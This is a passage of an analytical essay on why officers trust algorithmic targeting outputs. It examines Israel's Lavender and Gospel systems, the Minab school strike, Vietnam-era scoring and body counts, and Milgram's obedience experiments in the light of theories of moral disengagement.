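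Calling errors inevitable is a common excuse that is hard to describe as displacement. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. When it misses a tumor, the developers can say that they always expected some misses because statistical systems make errors, so nobody seems to have done anything wrong. An officer who knew that about one in ten of Lavender's names was mistaken could likewise treat a civilian's death as an expected result of a sound method, without claiming that Lavender or anyone else was responsible. This excuse belongs with the bugs that programmers call inevitable, which Nissenbaum lists separately from the use of the computer as a scapegoat.

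She was concerned with what happens after a harm, when everyone has a reason not to accept responsibility. She didn't claim that the people involved felt innocent, since someone can blame the computer at an inquiry and still feel guilty about what he did.

### What Milgram's volunteers were following

Milgram's experiments are the best test of the displacement view because they measured how far people would go when someone else took responsibility. Milgram ran them in the early 1960s, mostly at Yale University. Each volunteer believed he was helping with research on punishment and learning. He read out a memory test to a "learner" in another room, played by an actor, and was told to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer. The 30 switches went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, and the experimenter told the volunteer to move up one switch each time. The shocks were fake, but at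 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering.

In Milgram's first study, 26 of the 40 volunteers went up to 450 volts. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, Milgram had described the procedure to psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults, and all of them predicted that no one would go that far.

In a later variation, an actor posing as another volunteer gave the orders. The experimenter explained the procedure but left before saying which shocks to use. The actor then proposed going up one switch after every mistake and insisted on it. Only four of 20 volunteers went to 450 volts. The laboratory, the machine and the learner's protests were much the same, so the experimenter's standing mattered.

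Milgram explained this with what he called the agentic state. He thought that people who enter a hierarchy can come to see themselves as agents who carry out another person's wishes. They feel responsible to the authority but no longer for what it tells them to do. This is a nearly pure case of displacement of responsibility, and if Milgram's account of the experiments is right, one could expect an officer to feel the same way toward a machine his army had told him to obey.

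The case of the ordinary man can't settle where a machine's authority comes from, though, because he lacked both the experimenter's place in the hierarchy and his scientific knowledge. The experimenter used both. When a volunteer worried about the learner, the experimenter, who seemed to know, assured him that the shocks might be painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. A volunteer who continued after hearing this may have thought that the experimenter was responsible, or may have believed him.

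Milgram's own figures also fit the agentic state less well than one might expect. He asked volunteers to divide responsibility among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end and those who had refused both assigned the experimenter a little under 40 percent. The obedient volunteers assigned themselves less, about 36 percent against 48, and assigned the difference to the learner. In Bandura's terms, that is closer to blaming the victim than to displacing responsibility onto an authority. However, the volunteers answered after the experiment, when those who had obeyed had more to justify.

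*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers, of whom 43.6 percent went to the maximum. Eight of the 14 design features it examined affected obedience. These included how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far he was from the volunteer, how close the volunteer was to the learner, physically and in other ways, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey. Cummings cites some of these results in support of the moral buffer, noting that 35 percent of volunteers refused to go on when the learner was out of reach, compared with 70 percent when he was in sight. In the version that produced the second figure, the volunteer also had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate. So distance from the learner made obedience easier, whatever the volunteers thought about who was responsible.

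#### Followers of science

The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not Nick Haslam, who wrote *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher reject the idea of an agentic state. Their doubts began with a BBC study in which they randomly divided men into guards and prisoners. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they report that the men acted as members of a group only to the extent that they identified with it, rather than simply conforming to their roles. The prisoners' sense of being a group helped them challenge the guards successfully. Later, a committed faction planned a much harsher regime because its members believed in it. Haslam and Reicher think Milgram's volunteers likewise continued because they identified with science, thought the research was worthwhile and wanted it to succeed.

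Some of the best evidence for this comes from the prods, four phrases that the experimenter used on reluctant volunteers. He moved to the next prod only if the last one failed. The psychologist Jerry Burger used the same four in partial replications of the experiment. He stopped these at 150 volts to protect the volunteers, and recorded how many people continued after each prod.

| Prod | Wording | Share who continued |
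|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Please continue" | 64% |
| 2 | "The experiment requires that you continue" | 46% |
| 3 | "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 10% |
| 4 | "You have no other choice, you must go on" | 0% |

Only the fourth prod is plainly an order, and it never worked. But the four are hard to compare, because anyone who heard the fourth had already resisted the other three. Later researchers avoided this problem by giving different prods to different people, who were asked to pick insulting adjectives for increasingly likable groups. People were more likely to continue when the prod appealed to the goals of science and less likely when it sounded like an order. Nobody seemed to get hurt in that task, so it is a weak substitute for Milgram's, but the result agrees with Burger's.

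Other evidence limits how far this reading can go. In one of Milgram's versions, the volunteers could choose the level of every shock, and only one of 40 went to the maximum. They were taking part in the same science, so the experimenter's instructions to the others to go higher mattered a great deal. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reports that obedience was as high in a test that people thought was for commercial marketing. According to the British Psychological Society, Burger and his colleagues reached the more modest conclusion that the experiments showed less about obedience than people suppose, and more about how unfamiliar situations lead people to act out of character.

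Burger's team also found some support for the displacement view. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter in an online textbook, a sense of personal responsibility played a crucial part in people's decisions to stop. Concern for the victim made them reluctant but didn't necessarily make them disobey. One would expect this if people who continue have stopped feeling responsible, whatever persuaded them.

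#### What each reading implies for target lists

If Milgram was right about the agentic state, an officer using Lavender's target list would feel relieved of responsibility because his army had adopted the system. He would feel much the same about a list that clerks had compiled by hand, as long as it came down the same chain of command. Believing that the machine was impartial would add little to that relief.

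On Haslam and Reicher's reading, an officer goes along with the output because he believes in the enterprise, which could be the war, his unit or the modern, scientific way of fighting. This counts against the displacement view, because a committed follower regards the act as partly his own and is proud of it. But it doesn't establish the rival view, because believing in a cause is different from believing that a particular man is a militant, and Bandura's list already covers belief in a cause under moral justification.

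Responses to the prods suggest that soldiers would be more likely to obey if told "the protocol requires this" than "you have no choice", although soldiers, unlike Milgram's volunteers, can't simply leave. The second prod attributes the demand to the experiment rather than the experimenter, much as an officer might attribute a strike to the system. A supporter of the displacement view would say that participants then hold the experiment responsible for the act. A defender of a separate mechanism would say that the prod makes continuing look like a procedural requirement that nobody chose. Burger's percentages are compatible with both explanations.

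Milgram's design also leaves out the belief that matters most to the dispute, which is that it is right to harm the victim. The volunteers knew the learner only as a pleasant man who had made mistakes on a memory test. Most volunteers, including many who obeyed, were visibly distressed, and some sweated and trembled. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* treats such conflict as a typical part of obedience, in which a person sees a demand as immoral and then resolves the conflict by complying. An analyst who believes that the software has identified a militant may never feel that conflict. If analysts approve such names calmly and become distressed only over names they doubt, that would be evidence for a separate mechanism. If they are uneasy about the whole list and calm themselves by saying that it isn't their decision, displacement explains it better.

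### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab that morning. Iranian officials said at least 165 people died, most of them children, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* says the strike killed more than 100 schoolchildren and that Airwars researchers recorded victims' names and ages from public sources.

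The school's building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, and the school got its own entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. All of this was visible in satellite images. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly used that label to set the coordinates for the strike.

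The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, says that one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Others later reviewed the building several times without updating the record. American doctrine has an optional step for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone took it.

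Maven had helped to produce the first day's targets, so people reasonably asked whether AI had picked the school. Officials said this was unlikely, but much of the public discussion remained focused on the question. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) argued that the debate about AI was obscuring the fact that Americans were to blame.

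The historian Kevin Baker made a similar case in a Guardian essay on March 26, summarized in a blog post by Tom (2026). Baker described failures of human judgment that had kept a primary school on a target list for a decade. He argued that systems such as Maven place lethal human decisions beyond accountability, whether or not their makers intend this. In his view, asking whether AI chose the school hid the choices that people had made. This is an unusual case of Nissenbaum's scapegoat because the computer may have done very little, yet it still drew attention away from the people who kept the records and approved the strike.

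Later reporting gave AI a somewhat larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays a September Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. These officials named old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. With Maven, staff did work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours. The newsletter's headline is a small example of what Baker complained about, since it attributes to AI alone what the article calls a cascade of failures.

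The official findings were still secret in the autumn. A preliminary assessment in March had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be published until after November 3 at the earliest.

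#### Blame afterwards and authority beforehand

Nearly everyone who spoke about Minab put the responsibility somewhere else. President Trump blamed Iran rather than a machine, telling reporters on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. An American official later told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Commentators blamed AI, and Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data". These statements all came after the strike and don't show what the officers who set the coordinates felt at the time.

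The excuse people give for an act may not reflect what they were thinking when they did it. At his trial in Jerusalem, Adolf Eichmann displaced responsibility by saying he had only followed orders, and the trial helped to make Milgram's account of obedience persuasive. *Shock Treatment* points to later historical research which found that Eichmann and other Nazi functionaries knew what they were doing and believed in it, so he probably hadn't needed to displace responsibility in order to act.

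A defender of the displacement view can answer that a future excuse could ease an officer's conscience before he acts. On Bandura's account, people hold back because they anticipate condemning themselves, and an officer who knows he will be able to say "the system cleared it" may anticipate less condemnation. That is plausible, but showing it requires evidence of what people thought at the time, not just evidence that they later used the excuse.

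For Minab, one piece of evidence concerns the time before the strike. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. These staff could have taken the lack of a flag as a sign that the record was sound, which would be a mistaken belief about the target. They could also have felt that checking the record was Maven's job and no longer theirs, which would be displacement. The Just Security article suggests the first explanation when it says that AI may have given an old error a "false aura of analytical confidence". Nobody has reported which explanation is correct, or whether these staff were involved with this target.

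The error also began with a person, who had entered the building in a database as part of a naval base. For about ten years, the people who read the entry took it as fact. Part of what looks like trust in algorithms may therefore be trust in anything an institution has written down. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions to find inaccuracies "that human review missed". If they work well, officers will have more reason to trust a target the software hasn't flagged, and a better excuse for not checking it themselves.

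## The view that numbers justify what has already been decided

On a third view, leaders already want the strikes for reasons of strategy, politics or revenge, and the numbers make those strikes acceptable to somebody. The decision to strike therefore comes before the machine's output, whereas the first two views put the output first. Brian Merchant, a technology reporter quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* (2024), said that AI gives armies a rationale "to assert an agenda they already had".

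If this view is right, we should expect the demand for strikes to come before the evidence for them, and officials to ignore figures that get in their way. General Franks ignored such a figure in 2003, when he went ahead with all 30 bombing raids despite the forecast. One case doesn't establish a pattern, however, and the fullest early record of how armies use such numbers comes from Vietnam.

### Scores, bodies and false reports in Vietnam

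In 1967 the American military began to grade the South Vietnamese countryside by computer. Its Hamlet Evaluation System combined a population database with monthly surveys to monitor the campaign against the insurgents. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the system as highly controversial even at the time.

At first, American advisers in each district graded every hamlet from A to E on 18 indicators of security and development, and a computer combined the grades. An adviser could not visit all his hamlets in a month, so much of what he reported came from South Vietnamese officials. He also knew his superiors hoped to see progress. In late 1967 the Johnson administration told Americans that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in fairly secure places. A few weeks later, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

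So far this fits the third view, since the administration was already committed to the war and used the scores to defend it. But the scores also influenced the bombing. In a revised version of the system, a mainframe computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security rating between 1 and 5, then printed it rounded to a whole number. Air Force planners used hamlet security as one factor when they allocated each week's bombing missions. Economists later compared hamlets just above and below a rounding point, such as those rated 2.49 and 2.51. These hamlets had been similar, but those the computer rounded down were more likely to be bombed.

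This counts against a strong form of the view. If planners had used the ratings only to justify strikes they had already chosen, the rounding would have made no difference. Leaders had already decided to bomb heavily, but the ratings helped determine which villages were bombed.

The body count in Vietnam was a cruder number, and it came after the killing. General William Westmoreland's strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than their side could replace them, so the count of the dead became the main measure of success. A high count helped officers win promotion, and some units rewarded it with leave. Soldiers therefore had good reason to inflate the count and to record dead civilians as guerrillas. Between December 1968 and May 1969, in an operation called Speedy Express, the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons.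 An internal Army inquiry later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians.

Many of the people who passed these numbers upward didn't believe them. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed generals who had held command in Vietnam, and most of those who replied said the counts were often inflated. Officers who doubted a count could still use it in briefings or to help their careers if they thought their superiors would accept it.

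President Nixon had decided to bomb Cambodia, a neutral country, and to hide this from Congress. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote that the Pentagon's computers had been "fixed" to turn genuine strike reports into false ones for government leaders to read. He wrote that the leaders felt privileged to see secret documents and believed them because "the computer itself had spoken".

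The raids began in March 1969. The Harvard Crimson's *revolution* recalled in July 1973 that Nixon had told television viewers in 1970 that America had scrupulously respected Cambodia's neutrality until then. That summer, a former Air Force major, Hal Knight, told senators how he had helped to hide the raids. He received the real coordinates by courier, gave them to the radar crews who guided the bombers, burned the records, and reported strikes on cover targets in South Vietnam. People therefore did much of the falsifying before any report reached a computer in Washington, and Weizenbaum's account overstates the machines' part. But the deception reached even the Secretary of the Air Force, Robert Seamans, who didn't know about the raids.

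In the case of Cambodia, the decision clearly came before the numbers, but the numbers were used to hide the bombing, not to justify it. Nixon knew the reports were false, so they can't have eased his conscience. Those who believed the reports hadn't approved the raids, so they had nothing to excuse.

Weizenbaum's wider argument depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. The SSRC's entry on *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that deciding is a computation, which a program could in principle carry out, while choosing takes judgment and can involve factors such as emotion. By that distinction, Nixon chose to bomb Cambodia and the computers only processed the paperwork. Yet Weizenbaum also wrote that computers had effectively chosen which Vietnamese hamlets to bomb, while the officers operating them had no idea how they worked. That claim is closer to the view that people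 take outputs for findings, and it overstates what happened if hamlet ratings were one factor among several.

### Why mass bombing needed individual targets

The best evidence for the third view from a recent war is a 2026 study of Israeli targeting in *Big Data & Society* by the sociologist Ori Schwarz (not to be confused with the political theorist Elke Schwarz). He and the researcher Adam Raz separately interviewed Israeli reserve officers who knew the targeting systems, some from intelligence and some from the air force. The study combines these interviews with official statements and press investigations. Some officers would not discuss matters they weren't allowed to talk about, and those who agreed to be interviewed may not be typical.

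He starts with a puzzle about the first phase of the Gaza war, from October 8 to 27, 2023, when Israel bombed from the air before its main ground invasion. The army boasted that it was selecting targets with its most sophisticated tools. Yet women and children made up 64 percent of the people killed, more than 4,300 in all, and entire neighborhoods were in ruins. An army that only wanted to flatten a city wouldn't need software to tell one building from another.

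His answer is that the army wanted to bomb on a huge scale but had not given up its legal procedures for bombing. The laws of war require attackers to aim only at military targets, and the Israeli army had built this requirement into its routine, with lawyers taking part in the approval of targets. Each target therefore needed its own link to Hamas. Software could help produce such links by the thousand, a process Ori Schwarz compares to turning hay into needles. Every building then had a separate reason for its destruction, and together the reasons covered whole districts.

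The demand for targets began long before the war. In earlier conflicts the air force had run out of known targets after a few weeks, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI. In 2019 the army set up a Targeting Directorate to build a "bank" of targets in advance. Soldiers there soon reported pressure to skip detailed checks, and the most productive teams got days off, much as American units in Vietnam had earned leave for their body counts. The army also changed its procedures so that it could bomb a target months after analysts had produced it, without examining it again.

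After the war began, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly criticized the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, for bombing only 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours. Halevi said he didn't have 5,000 targets. "I don't care," Netanyahu is said to have answered. If the report is accurate, Netanyahu wanted a certain amount of bombing before anyone had found enough targets. *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, published by 4S, a scholarly society for the study of science, similarly argues that Israel's strategy created a need for an unbroken stream of targets.

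#### How the queue worked

Lavender scored people, while a second system, the Gospel, proposed buildings and other sites. The Gospel searched billions of items of data, including intercepted calls and aerial photographs, for places that resembled targets analysts had approved before. It then gave analysts a queue of candidates, each with a probability and a level of importance. The officers insisted that the software only organized their work. One described a case with 10,000 candidates and perhaps 100 real targets, in which the machine's only function was to show analysts where to look first.

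One senior intelligence officer was proud of how strict the Gospel was. A target needed two independent sources, he said, and "if you violate it, the machine won't let you". You couldn't ask it for a favor, as you could a colleague. But he also said that users could lower the confidence threshold. In normal times nobody would investigate a candidate with a probability below 80 percent, because it would waste time, but in wartime they could decide to.

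Lowering this threshold sent weaker candidates to analysts at a time when the army was demanding more targets, though an analyst still had to examine each candidate before a strike could be approved. Only the demand had changed, as the third view predicts, and the building was no more likely to be military than it had been the week before.

#### "The moral cover"

Another senior intelligence officer described how he could use a target as justification. He imagined the system giving him a building with a Yakhont missile underneath it, when he knew that bringing down the complex would kill hundreds of civilians. The target would give him an excuse for what he called extermination. "It gives me the moral cover," he said. He asked what it mattered now whether there had been targets under all the houses, when the town of Beit Hanoun was "a pile of dust". He said that having targets was important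 for moral justification.

He also gave a military reason for the destruction, saying that soldiers were safer when they advanced into areas the air force had already flattened, and he called this method more ethical toward them. That reason doesn't depend on anything about a particular house, but it explains why commanders might want a target under every house.

This officer calls the target an excuse. He doesn't mistake a choice for a finding, as the analyst does on the first view, or say that the machine is responsible. His words are therefore strong evidence that at least one insider saw the outputs in line with the third view. However, he was speaking after the bombing and may have understood it differently at the time.

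Ori Schwarz argues that a system free of errors could have legitimated the same destruction, because it would still have supplied a separate legal reason for each of thousands of strikes. Body counts in Vietnam helped to justify killing because people could inflate them, but an excuse can also be true, as in Schwarz's example, where the missile is really there. His argument therefore doesn't depend on bad data, and a more accurate system might even make the destruction easier to justify.

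Some of his interviewees would reject this cynical picture of their work. One said he had run a live trial comparing the AI with human analysts and found that, in most cases, the AI was right more often. If he had followed the analysts, he said, "I would bomb more innocent people." He didn't give figures, but he seems to have cared whether the targets were real. Ori Schwarz counts such tests among the ways the systems gained moral standing, but they can also be honest attempts to avoid killing the wrong people.

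The army denies that Lavender's names went onto kill lists unchecked, and it says the Gospel is a technical tool whose recommendations a researcher can trace to the underlying intelligence. It also disputes the Gaza Health Ministry's casualty data, which it called "replete with inconsistencies" in a statement to The Washington Post. Some independent evidence supports the claim that people checked. Officers reportedly noticed that an AI system had mistaken a list of high school students taking an exam for a list of possible militants, an error that could have made 1,000 teenagers targets.

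Careful checking would be a good answer to Abraham's sources, who described human review as a rubber stamp. It does less to answer Ori Schwarz, who argues that when a lawyer properly examines every target, each strike becomes easier to defend and nobody has to defend the strikes as a whole.

### Analysts who distrusted the numbers

The same interviews contain some of the best evidence against the idea that soldiers readily believe a computed score. One interviewee who had experience building the systems said that analysts wouldn't trust a model that just gave them probabilities of 80 or 90 percent. They had to understand what the ranking depended on, and to see over time that it agreed with the story they already had in mind. If it didn't, they dropped it. He said the army had created and abandoned an "enormous" number of systems before and during the war.

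What analysts wanted was an explanation that somebody could challenge. One officer said that approving a target required a proof, and that a proof had to be a human story. A more senior person would suggest another interpretation, and the analyst would have to defend his own. Legal advisers asked how he would explain the target "tomorrow in The Hague", meaning before an international court. (He admitted that people were sometimes lazy, and put a candidate into the pool because they didn't have the energy to do more.)

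They had good reasons for their distrust. A model might give a high score to a restaurant because several militants eat there. It might treat dialogue from a film on television as a real conversation about terrorism. A technical officer added that good results on test data don't show how a system will perform on new cases, where a mistake can kill someone. He said that his team showed analysts the variables behind a prediction, and that nobody used the prediction to produce targets until the analysts could explain why those variables mattered.

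A senior officer once proposed sending the highest-scoring targets straight to the aircraft, and said that an error rate below 1 percent would be legitimate. The officers who recalled this said the army refused because nobody wanted to set an international precedent and the law required a person to answer for each mistake. One said that even 99.1 percent accuracy wasn't good enough for the military. This seems to conflict with Abraham's report that the army adopted Lavender's lists at 90 percent accuracy. The stricter standard may have applied only to full automation, in which case the army could avoid it by keeping a person in the process for 20 seconds.

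#### Sharon's name

The developers found the analysts' caution frustrating. One complained that the analysts wanted a certainty "that is not 100% but 200%". His team played down the AI by arranging for an analyst who opened a target to see that "Sharon" had gone over it first. Sharon is the study's name for a former intelligence officer whom everyone regarded as the best at targets. This person had moved to the technical team to label data and validate the software's proposals. Analysts trusted a target with Sharon's name attached, but started again from the beginning when someone told them it was "just the model".

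This is nearly the opposite of algorithmic objectivity. The analysts gave cognitive authority to a respected colleague but not to the machine, and the developers hid the machine because its impersonality put people off. If most targeting staff respond the same way, outputs do not ease their consciences by looking impartial.

But the solution worked, in that analysts accepted targets that software had generated and probably felt that they were relying on human judgment. Their trust was reasonable if Sharon had studied each target closely, but if Sharon had hundreds to get through, they were taking the name as a sign of more scrutiny than the targets had received. The interviews don't show which was the case.

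The demand for a story is similarly ambiguous. It protects civilians if analysts throw out candidates they can't explain, such as the restaurant. But an intelligent person with a lot of data and a quota can probably find a story for almost any building with a high score. The story would then justify the score, and the score would justify a strike that someone already wanted. Records of how often analysts rejected a candidate because no story fitted would help show which of these happens, but the army has published none.

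These analysts also differ sharply from B., for whom the machine's coldness made things easier. The two groups may have used different systems, or the same ones at different stages of the war, and Ori Schwarz's interviewees had some reason to describe themselves as careful. Both accounts may also be true, since people who distrust a number when they're free to question it may still act on it when their superiors order them to.

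### An alibi, or an instrument

Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that AI gives armies two alibis for widespread killing. If a strike kills the wrong people, the army can call it a mechanical miscalculation, so that nobody seems to have intended it. If critics accuse the army of automated killing, it can point to the person who approved the strike. Downey thinks this person has become a "convenient fallacy". Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* agrees that armies keep just enough human control on paper to deflect responsibility.

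The alibis conflict, since one blames the machine and the other denies that the machine decided anything, but an army can still use both, on different days or for different critics. Ori Schwarz also heard both from his interviewees, who described AI as a simple tool when they wanted to show that people were in charge, and as a strict enforcer of rules when they wanted to show that people couldn't cheat.

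Downey's claim about mechanical error is closest to displacement of responsibility and applies only when there is a mistake to excuse, unlike the moral cover that Ori Schwarz's officer described. Downey comes nearer to that kind of cover when he discusses thresholds and suggests that a political fixation on danger can enter a system through the values its operators set. "Patterns of imminent threat can be always found where needed," he writes. Vasji Badalic, a criminologist whose remarks The Spokesman-Review reprinted, raised a related worry that relatives, propagandists and people who handle money may communicate as militants do without being combatants, and that somebody has to decide who counts as a combatant.

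Downey's evidence for political tuning is thin. He relies on an Israeli officer, Colonel Yoav, who said his unit ranked results, set thresholds, and updated its systems 150 times in ten days during the 2021 war because of unusual cases. Downey suspects that the updates added doubtful people to the target list. But Yoav was talking about keeping the systems running, and the updates could just as well have fixed faults that produced doubtful targets.

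The essay also contains a tension. Downey writes that AI has an "agentic force" of its own, which summons threats and pushes people aside. If so, the machine is one of the causes of the killing, and an army that blames it has a partial excuse, not merely an alibi.

The sociologist Anthony King gives AI less credit. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), for which he spoke to 126 people, he examines the armed forces and technology companies of the United States, Britain and Israel. He describes AI as a product of collective human expertise that becomes useful only when organizations rebuild themselves around it. He argues that even when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". In a Georgia Tech commentary (2026), a former naval intelligence officer makes a similar point about the war with Iran, arguing that digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them.

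*Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) compares the British Army's work on mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020 with American support for Ukraine in 2022. In Liverpool, soldiers used data to decide where to send tests, which King believes saved many lives. For Ukraine, an American headquarters used data and AI to help find Russian targets, many of which Ukrainian forces then hit with artillery and rockets. The methods were alike, and people had settled the aims beforehand, which suggests how much the purpose matters.

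So King agrees with the third view that human purposes come first, but he thinks the numbers mainly help armies find targets. In Ukraine the numbers had to be accurate, because a rocket fired at an empty barn is wasted. Accuracy matters less to an attacker who also gains from hitting the wrong building. +972 Magazine reports that Israel used cheap unguided bombs on junior suspects, whom one officer called "garbage targets". An army in that position loses little by treating a target as a justification, although this doesn't show that Israel's analysts did so.

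King reports the 20-second reviews and says the Gospel raised output from 50–100 targets a year to 100 a day. Alnajar's review of King's book objects that it leaves a problem unsolved, because choosing to defer to a machine isn't the same as overseeing it. The objection seems right. It also shows that King's "collective" choice may belong mostly to the people who adopted the system and set the pace, and that the analysts who spend hours approving names inherit that choice.

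The tools may also have changed what leaders wanted. Soldiers and others familiar with Israeli practice told The Washington Post that the army had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and some argued that automation had made this possible by producing so many targets so fast. A government that could find only 50 targets a year would have had to plan a different war or openly drop its legal procedures. To that extent, "already decided" is too strong. Leaders may have already wanted to bomb heavily, then learned how heavily they could from the size of the target bank.

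### Who has to believe the justification?

A justification works only if somebody accepts it. An air force officer interviewed by Ori Schwarz illustrated this while trying to show that his service behaved better than the ground forces. If a ground commander wanted a house destroyed because it spoiled his view, the officer said, the air force would refuse because it documents every bomb. But the commander could ask a nearby tank to fire three shells at the house, and "a tank doesn't ask questions". Commanders have to find a target number to put on the form only when someone asks them for a reason.

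Netanyahu's reported answer to Halevi suggests that political leaders need the least persuading. The Israeli public may not have needed much either. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says he came to think his exposés had no effect on Israeli readers, and sensed that some were happy to read about the killing. This is one journalist's impression of a country at war, but if he is right, precise scores did little to persuade the Israeli public, some of whom might have accepted the bombing even without any targets.

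Foreign audiences are a more plausible target for this kind of justification. Ben Saul, a United Nations expert on human rights and counterterrorism, told +972 Magazine that overreliance on these systems lent a "veneer of rationality" to the destruction. But Saul himself was not persuaded, and neither were many of the governments and human rights groups that condemned the bombing. The American public in 1967 was more willing to believe official figures about the Vietnam War, until the Tet Offensive made statistics about secure hamlets sound absurd.

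Ori Schwarz considers pilots an important audience for this kind of justification, because they had to drop the bombs and had long thought of themselves as moral people who followed legal procedures. He suggests that the systems spared them a dilemma by turning each house into a legitimate target, though he admits that nobody knows whether they would have refused otherwise. A pilot typically gets coordinates and an order, so he may never see a probability. He has to trust that someone competent has checked the target, and he could have the same trust in a target that clerks had found by hand.

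A legal adviser who asks how an analyst would explain a target in The Hague is asking what a judge would later accept. He can approve the target without feeling sure that the building is military if the file contains two sources, a plausible story and a record of who checked it. Porter's officials faced a similar problem because they had to defend their decisions to suspicious outsiders. A number helps the adviser's file but would look weak on its own.

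The analysts wrote these justifications and were the first people who had to accept them. They accepted a target when it came with reasons they could follow or the name of someone they admired, but not when it came with only a score.

The third view therefore depends on trust, but less on trust in numbers than it first seems, and the people at the top need hardly any. A leader can think a target list is a pretext, as long as the people who must approve or carry out the strikes take it seriously. Each of those people may in turn be relying on what someone else will think. Kinnard's generals kept reporting body counts they doubted to their superiors, so a number can pass through many levels of an organization without anybody believing it. Eventually it has to reach people who believe it, or at least people whom everyone else expects to believe it.

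The third view and the first can therefore both be true of the same strike. A minister who wanted the bombing uses the target as a justification, and this excuse is better because the officer three levels down is sincere. The officer never heard the minister's wishes and takes the checked and documented target on the screen as a fact about a building.

The officer who spoke of moral cover doesn't clearly fit either position. He knew that a target could serve as an excuse, yet he still said that it covered him. He may have meant that it protected him from the judgment of others, in which case he had to ease his own conscience some other way. Or he may have meant that it eased his conscience too, as long as he looked at one building at a time.

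## The view that impersonal calculation restrains killing

An officer who trusts a target list may be right to trust it. B. preferred Lavender to a soldier in mourning, and armies have long known that grief, fear and anger impair soldiers' judgment. If a calculation picks out militants more reliably than vengeful people do, an officer who overrules it on instinct will kill more civilians than one who defers to it. Deferring would then be responsible, and the officer would have good reason to be calm, so moral disengagement would not be needed to explain his calm.

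### Arkin's unemotional machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed this argument for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he says he thinks such machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and gives six reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed. It can carry sensors that are better than human eyes. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from more sources in the time available. And a robot working beside soldiers could report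 their crimes, which might lead them to commit fewer.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically, and those who had lost a teammate committed more violations. B. feared something similar from a soldier who had lost a friend. But the survey covered the conduct of troops on the ground, so it is weak evidence about analysts who identify targets from a desk.

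Arkin's reasons also apply unevenly to decision-support systems. His points about stress and combining information apply well. His point about self-protection does not, because an analyst is in no danger while waiting for better information. His point about anger applies only in part. Although Lavender itself had no emotions, the people who chose its threshold had all lived through October 7.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin wrote that if machines outperformed soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them. But he supported a moratorium until such weapons met international standards, wanted them used only alongside soldiers in narrowly defined situations, and held that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. He expected developing them to take a long time, and he had wars between states in mind rather than counterinsurgency,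 so his argument applies poorly to Gaza and Somalia.

### When formulas beat experts

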